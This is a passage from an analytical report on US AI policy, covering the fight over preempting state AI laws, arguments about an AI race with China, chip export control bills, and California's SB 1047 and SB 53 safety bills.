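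David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, led the push to put preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill, with the support of Republican leaders. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, all Republicans, also opposed it. Preemption threatened to cost the defence bill votes it needed. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and PYMNTS quotes him saying that for this bill "you have to build a separate coalition".

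Congress was willing to legislate about China in the same bill. The version it enacted that month contains many AI provisions, and *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes it as supporting both AI safety and separation from China. Members who wanted to act against a foreign rival could vote for measures aimed at that rival. Preemption restrained states such as Arkansas and California, and members had to accept several claims before they could see its connection to China.

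### An objection without a common enemy

The opponents of preemption fit much of the definition of a negative coalition, like the one that brought down the Ukrainian government in 2004. They agreed on what they opposed, but for widely different reasons. Greene said she could not imagine "destroying federalism". Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters president, who had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, called the moratorium a disaster for working people, as The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US Congress battle over state AI regulations heats up* reports. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator who had spent five years at Google, objected to the ban's length, calling ten years "a lifetime in technology" in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

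Some opponents of the moratorium named the AI companies as an enemy. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that Joe Allen, an ally of the populist Steve Bannon, warned Trump against handing control of AI to "tech corps". But the governors, who were probably the hardest opponents for Republican senators to ignore, praised the industry's growth and defended their own authority over it. Cantwell, who led the Democrats, had herself called AI a race at the May hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

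That was enough to block a bill twice in six months, and it may have been an advantage. A business-friendly governor would have found it harder to join a campaign purely against Big Tech. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in December that the industry's rushed attempts at preemption had "activated a movement" (MLex, *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA*, 2025), though he had an interest in saying so. The alliance has not had to show that it agrees on what a federal law should contain.

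China is the enemy most likely to appeal to both parties, but supporters of preemption kept adding Democrats to the list. When Cruz withdrew his compromise, he blamed its failure on those who "hated the moratorium", among them China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" who wanted to mandate "woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors. Trump's November post also complained of "Woke AI", and Scalise warned that states like California could wreck innovation. A Democratic senator worried about China had little reason to join an alliance that described her party as part of the threat, and Republican governors could see that the ban would restrict their states as much as California.

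### An executive order in place of a statute

On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI would bring "dominance across many domains". Its fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats Trump's sentence about China catching up.

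A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. The Constitution lets federal law override conflicting state law, but Congress passes federal statutes, so Trump could only tell agencies to use the powers they already had. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to consider whether some state laws force companies to deceive consumers, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

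Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. It had made the same objection to the president's order.

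The campaign's biggest apparent success is in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act was among the laws the industry most disliked, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law that mainly requires notifying the people affected, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. It is uncertain how much the administration contributed to this outcome, since the legislature had amended the act before and xAI was also suing.

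### Preemption as part of a bargain

House members made the first serious attempt to offer something in return for limiting state AI laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while imposing federal rules on the largest developers. They argued for uniform rules because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. They also argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

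Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, was wary because it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

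On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It would require the biggest developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their child protection laws, general consumer laws and rules for businesses that only use AI. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", but he said this after describing its protection from catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

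The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that. Democrats then won the House in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which a federal rule sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress required developers to report a serious accident within ten days, a state could still require a report within five, but it could not allow thirty. This would deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

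By early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law. The executive order remained in force, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in a chamber with a Democratic majority.

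### The race argument, premise by premise

Politicians usually give the race argument in a sentence. At full length it needs five premises.

1. The United States leads China in AI by a small enough margin that policy could decide who is ahead in a few years.
2. It matters a great deal who is ahead. The leader could gain a military and economic advantage, and Cruz adds that its values will spread through the technology.
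3. State laws slow American developers enough to affect the outcome. A company cannot easily build a different model for each state, so it has to follow the strictest law everywhere, and one legislature ends up setting policy for the country.
4. Chinese developers do not carry a comparable burden.
5. The protection that Americans lose when Washington blocks these laws is worth less than the speed their companies gain.

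If all five are true, blocking the state laws is a sensible policy even for someone who cares about safety. An authoritarian government that reached very powerful AI first might use it to dominate other countries, and might be no more careful in building it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz argues that AI is coming whether people like it or not, so the question is which nation wins.

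Breaking the argument into premises helps explain its poor record in Congress. The governors and Cantwell already accepted something close to the first two premises but disputed the third and fifth. Another speech about Chinese ambitions provides no evidence for either disputed premise. It may make listeners more anxious about China without persuading them that Utah's chatbot disclosure law helps Beijing.

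The third premise also combines two complaints: that the fifty states' laws differ, and that they are strict. A single strict federal law would resolve the first but not the second, which calls for weak rules everywhere. The moratorium offered uniformity by leaving no rules in place, at least until Congress acted. Guthrie promised that his committee would not "substitute something with nothing", but senators had no guarantee beyond that promise.

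### What the critics reply

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest critique of the argument. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts the goal of making a country safer from its rivals but concludes that removing safety rules would not achieve it. Abiri calls the belief that removing them would work the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it.

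The first assumption is that a lead lasts. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a country that gives up its safety rules loses its lead within months and is left without the rules. Defenders of the race argument can reply that a narrow gap also makes delay dangerous. Which side is right depends on why the gap is closing. If Chinese companies mostly copy American advances, going faster mostly gives them more to copy, but if they are advancing by their own efforts, an American delay loses ground.

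Defenders have a better answer if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow very quickly instead of disappearing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also note that espionage might wipe out even that kind of lead. Performance gaps measured in 2025 cannot settle whether a lead would grow this way, because people still did most of the research then.

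Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation. He argues that companies find clear rules easier to plan around, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, and a review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. The comparison is also limited because he praises well-designed rules, while the industry complains that fifty legislatures will not design them well or in the same way. If anything, the value of clarity supports a single federal law, but it does not justify going a decade without one.

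The third assumption is that a country that wins the race by dropping its safeguards ends up more secure. Abiri thinks it would face cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, then biological weapons that are easier to obtain, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them exposed, which is what "mutually assured" refers to in his title. Rendall and colleagues make a similar case from the history of arms races. They argue that a country that races may lose, frighten its rival into war, or build something that escapes human control, and they consider the last danger new.

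This reply is a strong argument against deregulation in general but a weaker defence of the state laws at stake in 2025. The governors were defending rules on deepfakes, copyright and disclosure, which would do little to stop a biological attack. The race argument is also weak against such rules, since a rule against sexual deepfakes would hardly delay the training of a new model. Both arguments are stronger when applied to laws aimed at the largest developers, and the industry did concentrate its lobbying on the bills in California and New York.

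Other critics question the usual account of the race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, partly because it could start one. Abiri lists Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) among the works that challenge the arms-race story and the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that an American sprint might lead it to start.

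A defender can answer that China's plans are hard to verify from outside and that waiting for proof could mean learning of them too late. That worry is reasonable with a closed government, and it justifies watching China closely and protecting American models from theft. But it justifies a ban on state laws only if the third premise holds. The fourth premise is also weaker than it sounds. China's *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for publicly available services that could influence opinion. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, but they impose a burden that American companies do not face.

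### How the labs use the argument

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its plans for AI, and the labs replied in March. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri quotes both as examples of companies using national security to resist oversight. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws that followed was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still writing of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

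The labs have an interest in lighter rules, so their estimates of how much a state law would slow them deserve the same caution as any industry's estimate of its compliance costs. That interest does not make a claim about China false. The uncomfortable answer to Floyd's question of who benefits is that a ban on state laws would certainly have helped the labs, whatever it did to China.

In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company also called for slower development, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Sacks told the labs that if they were worried, they should slow themselves down and not ask Washington to slow their competitors. Some venture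 capitalists allied with Trump suspected the largest companies of scheming to get regulations that would protect them from smaller ones.

The quarrel shows how loose the alliance for preemption was. The labs had given the race argument technical credibility, and the White House kept using it after several labs had asked for restraint. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had persuaded him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. To say so as a Republican in a swing state, he had to believe either that slowing down would not give China the lead or that it was worth the risk.

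### Votes in Congress and power in the executive

It is hard to find a vote in Congress that the China frame won. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but only as part of the president's whole budget, and the provision failed when senators considered it separately. The leadership also could not get preemption into the defence bill, the most favourable place for a national security argument. The frame may still have helped keep the idea alive among Republican leaders, who kept looking for another bill to attach it to. Preemption might also have done worse without the frame. We can't rule that out, because nobody in Congress tried to pass a moratorium without mentioning China.

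The China race argument had more effect through the executive branch, where its audience was one president who already believed it. In the terms of securitization theory, Congress rejected the claim that ordinary lawmaking was too slow, but the administration acted on it anyway. This led to a task force, a threat to withhold broadband money, a proposed FTC statement and perhaps part of Colorado's retreat, but not to the uniform national standard that was supposed to keep America ahead.

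The coalition against preemption has done better on the tests for durability, at least as a blocking coalition. It defeated the measure twice, with support from both parties each time, and its best-known Republican members stayed for the second fight. The new House will test it differently, because members will have to decide which federal rules they would accept and how far states may exceed them. Trump can also veto whatever they pass, and Basu doubts there will be any consensus on federal regulation before early 2029.

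A later president could revoke Trump's order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. States that had kept their laws would continue enforcing them, while Colorado would have to pass its old requirements again.

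## Chip export controls and the alliance between China hawks and AI safety groups

Congress would not block state AI laws for the sake of beating China, but its members have been much more willing to restrict China. Their main tool is export controls, which limit sales abroad of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI. China hawks and AI safety groups both support these controls. The hawks want to slow China down, while the safety groups want time to proceed cautiously, or a way to limit who can train the largest models.

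### What the controls restrict

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Nvidia in California designs most of these chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Because each step has so few suppliers, Washington can affect the whole industry by giving orders to a handful of companies.

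On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for chip-related sales to China, which it would normally refuse to grant. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three layers. The first blocks the chips, the second covers the software and machinery for making them, and the third covers the components needed to build that machinery.

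The first version of the controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data link and sold China nearly the same chips under new names. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the bureau conceded that these chips could train models almost as well as the best chips, and in October 2023 it rewrote the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that stayed within the new rules. In December 2024 the Biden administration added limits on the fast memory that AI chips need. In its last week it announced a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration scrapped in May 2025 before companies had to comply.

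Some buyers broke the rules, and CSIS reports an estimate that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips had reached China. Chinese organisations could also rent restricted chips over the internet from data centres abroad.

### Two purposes for one rule

China hawks want export controls to leave China with as few advanced chips as possible, because the chips help it build weapons and compete with American companies.

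The first safety argument is that a longer lead gives American labs more time for safety work. If they were eighteen months ahead when their models started to become dangerous, they could spend six months on testing and still be a year ahead. If they were only two months ahead, the same six months would put them four months behind, so they would probably not stop at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of a year or two could give labs an extra six months to work on keeping superintelligence under control.

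Other safety researchers care more about the chips than about the US lead over China. Software is easy to copy, but a large cluster of chips is expensive, uses as much electricity as a town and comes from a few suppliers. A government with records of where the chips were could require a licence for the largest training runs. Two governments could use the same records to check that neither was breaking an agreement.

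China hawks and AI safety researchers can both support chip controls as a way to gain a lead over China but disagree about what to do with it. Hawks want to keep the lead, while cautious researchers want to use it to slow down and work on safety. An agreement with Beijing would divide them further, because safety researchers might gladly relax the controls in exchange for inspections, and hawks have little reason to give up controls that work.

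How well the controls work is also uncertain. Nvidia's main objection is that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, which would fund a rival industry and deprive Washington of its leverage. Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that the limits on chipmaking machinery are meant to slow that industry's development. The gap Abiri describes between the performance of American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force, but nobody can observe how fast it would have narrowed without them.

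### Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200

The controls stayed in place after the change of president in 2025, but they became less predictable. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The payment does not seem to reduce any risk the chips posed to national security.

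On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said officials would review applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) lists testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before export as one of the conditions. The day after the bureau announced the policy, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so those bound for China would have to enter the United States for testing, and the government could collect the duty when they did.

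Few chips seem to have reached China as a result. The government granted licences in May 2026, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there. Its newer Blackwell chips remained off limits throughout, so the hawks and safety groups kept the most important restriction. But they could no longer assume that the government would treat chips as a security question and leave them out of trade negotiations.

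### The GAIN AI Act

The alliance's first big attempt to write export limits into law was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. This gave companies short of chips a reason to join, and Microsoft did. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October. Nvidia then lobbied, with White House support, to remove it (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), and the final bill left it out.

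Republican leaders had hoped to use the same defence bill to preempt state AI laws. Within about a week, the White House failed to get preemption into the bill but kept the chip measure out. People on both sides of both fights invoked China. The White House said that state laws would help China catch up, and Banks said that selling it chips would do the same. Nvidia's allies argued that China would fall further behind if its developers depended on American hardware. Agreeing that China was the enemy did little to settle either fight, because the two sides disagreed about which policy would hurt it.

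### The chip bills of 2026

Supporters tried again in 2026 with several bills. The table shows where the bills stood in early December, based on Faisal and The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | House committee approved it 42–2; leaders agreed to put it in the defence bill |
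| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | House committee approved it 42–0; leaders agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | House committee approved it; leaders agreed to put it in the defence bill, with softer rules on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad | House passed it 369–22; the AI Overwatch Act now includes language on the same problem |

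A breakdown by party adds little here because every Republican and Democrat who voted on the Chip Security Act in committee supported it. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, introduced the MATCH Act with Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. However, members can vote for a bill in committee at little political risk if they expect someone else to stop it, as someone had in 2025.

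The opposition came mostly from industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter in September asking congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council argued that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Roll Call names Anthropic as the exception among the major AI companies. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML.

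In early November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities reportedly suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an agent and that he never gave her sensitive information. He stepped down but soon returned to his job.

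Support for the bills was already broad by then. Their backers had moved three of them into the defence bill in July, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The scandal mainly made it harder to oppose the bills. In a joint statement, Warren and Banks called for Congress to act, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting exports. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and his was the last approval the package needed.

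At a hearing the same day, Scott told Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism". Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The senators had two adversaries, a foreign government and a large American company, and each made the other look worse. Warren could attack a billionaire and Ricketts could attack China while both supported the same bills. It would be difficult for senators to combine the two targets in this way against a lab that had not sold anything to China.

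Neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill by 4 December. If Trump signs it before the end of the year, an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales could lapse in mid-2028, during the presidential campaign.

### Where the president divides the parties

The president has been a bigger obstacle than either party in Congress. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he called Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours the chip bills and fought preemption, said in November that the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard". The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports him adding that siding with Nvidia would now damage the White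 House.

Democrats have taken advantage of the split between Trump and his party. When the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesman answered that the same Democrats had done nothing while Biden let technology flow overseas. The parties nearly agree on the bills but still accuse each other of weakness towards China. This fits Myrick's finding that people judge a response to a foreign rival partly by which president makes it. Republican sponsors have stayed with the bills so far, but Republicans may find it harder to support a ban that Democrats describe as a rebuke to Trump.

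The TikTok law shows that a president can delay even a popular measure against China. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app's American business or see it banned. Congress passed a version of the bill in April as part of a foreign aid package, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by then he credited it with helping him win young voters. He told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the deadline. A deal closed in January 2026, a year late, and left ByteDance with just under a fifth of a new American-controlled company.

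The president did not enforce the TikTok law on time, even though it passed with large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld it, but it did eventually lead to a sale. The AI Overwatch Act would formally take the decision on Blackwell chips away from the president, but the Commerce Department would still be responsible for enforcement. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to block a licence for another chip over his objection.

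### Whether safety advocates should talk about national security

Many safety groups have cited national security as well as caution in arguing for chip controls, though they could have argued from caution alone. People who worry about AI disagree about whether citing national security is wise.

*Situational Awareness* helped make it respectable to name China as the enemy. Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He thought China would steal the labs' models unless the labs greatly improved their security, and that the US government would run the last stage of development, as it had run the Manhattan Project. He considered an authoritarian government with superintelligence about as dangerous as losing control of the technology, and thought a comfortable American lead was the best protection against both.

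*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the language of deterrence for a different purpose. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote it with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran a company with defence contracts. They argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten every rival's survival, so its rivals would sabotage its projects, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. Fear of this could stop any country from trying to win outright. Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that such a threat would restrain American projects as well as Chinese ones. A safety advocate can read the paper as an argument for restraint, made in terms that military leaders would accept.

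There is a tactical reason to write this way. Leicht observes that Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial product but might be willing to make a strategic weapon safer and more reliable.

Critics of Aschenbrenner rely heavily on Nathan Sears, who found in his case studies that attempts to unite the great powers tended to fail when each government came to see the danger as a threat to its own national security. The critics argue that predicting an inevitable race is partly a way to persuade people and could help start one, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned. They also complain that Aschenbrenner rejected a pause in development with almost no argument.

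One reply is that Sears's evidence is weaker than it looks. He counts an attempt as a failure partly because governments did not deal with the danger, so some of the link between national framing and bad outcomes follows from his definition. Existing distrust between great powers might also have led them both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate, in which case changing the words would not have helped much.

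Aschenbrenner's defenders add that neither a pause nor a global agreement seemed to have much political support, so security officials might be the only powerful people willing to listen. Critics answer that weak alternatives do not improve the national-security approach's record, and that Republicans care about other things too, as the fights over preemption later showed.

In March 2025, Leicht made a different argument against the claim of inevitability. He noted that defence contracts for AI were still tiny, that private investors were paying for progress, and that the president talked about AI mostly in civilian terms. Many of those who predicted a military takeover of AI also stood to benefit from one. Established labs could use secrecy and government contacts to keep out newcomers, and defence companies could win contracts.

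He expects five problems. Secrecy would shut out independent experts and weaken democratic oversight. The change would be very hard to undo. Countries without access to advanced AI might feel threatened enough to fight. Competition among American companies could suffer, and a military race would encourage everyone to neglect safety. He joked that organisations were hurrying to rename their safety institutes. Britain had just done so, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June.

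The history of chip controls is some evidence against the second drawback Leicht describes, that measures adopted in the name of security are hard to reverse. Trump turned a security restriction into a source of revenue within months. But Leicht is mainly concerned with deeper changes, such as secret research programmes and a Pentagon budget for frontier AI. Those create jobs and contracts that people will defend, whereas Nvidia had a strong reason to want the chip limits removed.

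On balance, the tactical argument holds for measures that act on China. Hawks and safety groups can both support chip controls and be truthful about their reasons. The argument is much less convincing for rules on American labs, because an advocate who has spent two years telling senators that China must not win has given them a reason to resist anything that slows American AI development.

### Chinese models in American companies

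China hawks have recently turned their attention from China's chip purchases to its open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt for free. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, published a report on these models. The announcement of the report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), claims that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI.

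The chairmen compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay about $5 billion to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the main examples of companies now using Chinese models.

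The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that its developers extracted from American models, for example by training on their answers. It concedes that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best, and that American companies offer no open-weight model to match them. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as a substitute. A bill that advanced in September would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

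The chairmen's main remedy is to replace the Chinese models with American ones, which safety groups will find harder to support than chip controls. Many of these groups worry about open weights because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. American open-weight models have the same problems. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. Safety researchers have said this about all advanced models for years, and it would justify better testing of all of them.

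### From chips to rules on American labs

The alliance has served its purpose fairly well. The limits on the most advanced chips have lasted more than four years and, unlike Biden's executive order on AI, survived a change of party in the White House. Hawks and safety groups both stayed in the alliance after losing the GAIN AI Act, and their bills are now close to becoming law. But smuggling has continued since the first rule, and the hearing in December suggests that enforcement was so weak that even Nvidia's chief executive admitted it.

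It is uncertain how much of this the safety groups achieved. Hawks had their own reasons for restricting chips in 2022 and could probably have found the votes for most of the 2026 bills without the safety groups. Safety groups brought technical knowledge and staff who kept working on the bills between scandals. Their clearest gain may be the Chip Security Act, because officials who can locate exported chips would have part of what they need to monitor large training runs. But the bill does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where American labs do most of their training.

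There is little sign that the alliance has carried over to rules on the labs. Speaker Johnson supports limits on chips for China but also defended the moratorium on state AI laws. Some advocates, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, work on both chip controls and lab rules. But despite the near-unanimous votes on chips, there is no federal law on testing or reporting by American developers. The FRONTIER Act, which would require both, had not left committee by early December 2026.

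A law on protecting model weights is still the most promising overlap between hawks and safety groups, and the chairmen's complaint about capabilities extracted from American models gives hawks a new reason to want one. But the labs have little reason to fight such a law, so passing it would not show whether hawks would impose a rule that the labs oppose.

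## California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature has twice passed safety rules for the largest AI developers, which Congress has not done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, after most of the industry had fought it. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Although the bills had the same author and the same governor, they are a flawed test of whether advocates should fight the labs or bargain with them, because Wiener changed what the law would require as well as how he argued for it.

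### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. No such model was known to exist when Wiener introduced the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 1047's requirements in its analysis of SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against hackers, make sure it could shut the whole system down, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

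The liability provisions worried companies most. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $50 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction.

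Supporters thought opponents exaggerated all this. The blog thezvi argued that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This describes much of the bill fairly but leaves out the ban on releasing dangerous models and the penalties for harm.

### A fight that split the labs

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed SB 1047, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist. They argued that compliance would be expensive, especially for startups, and that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open models, according to CalMatters (2024). Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

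The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its supporters included unions, Elon Musk, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI. Anthropic gave cautious support after Wiener accepted some of its amendments, while OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Many of them worked or had worked for a company that was lobbying against it.

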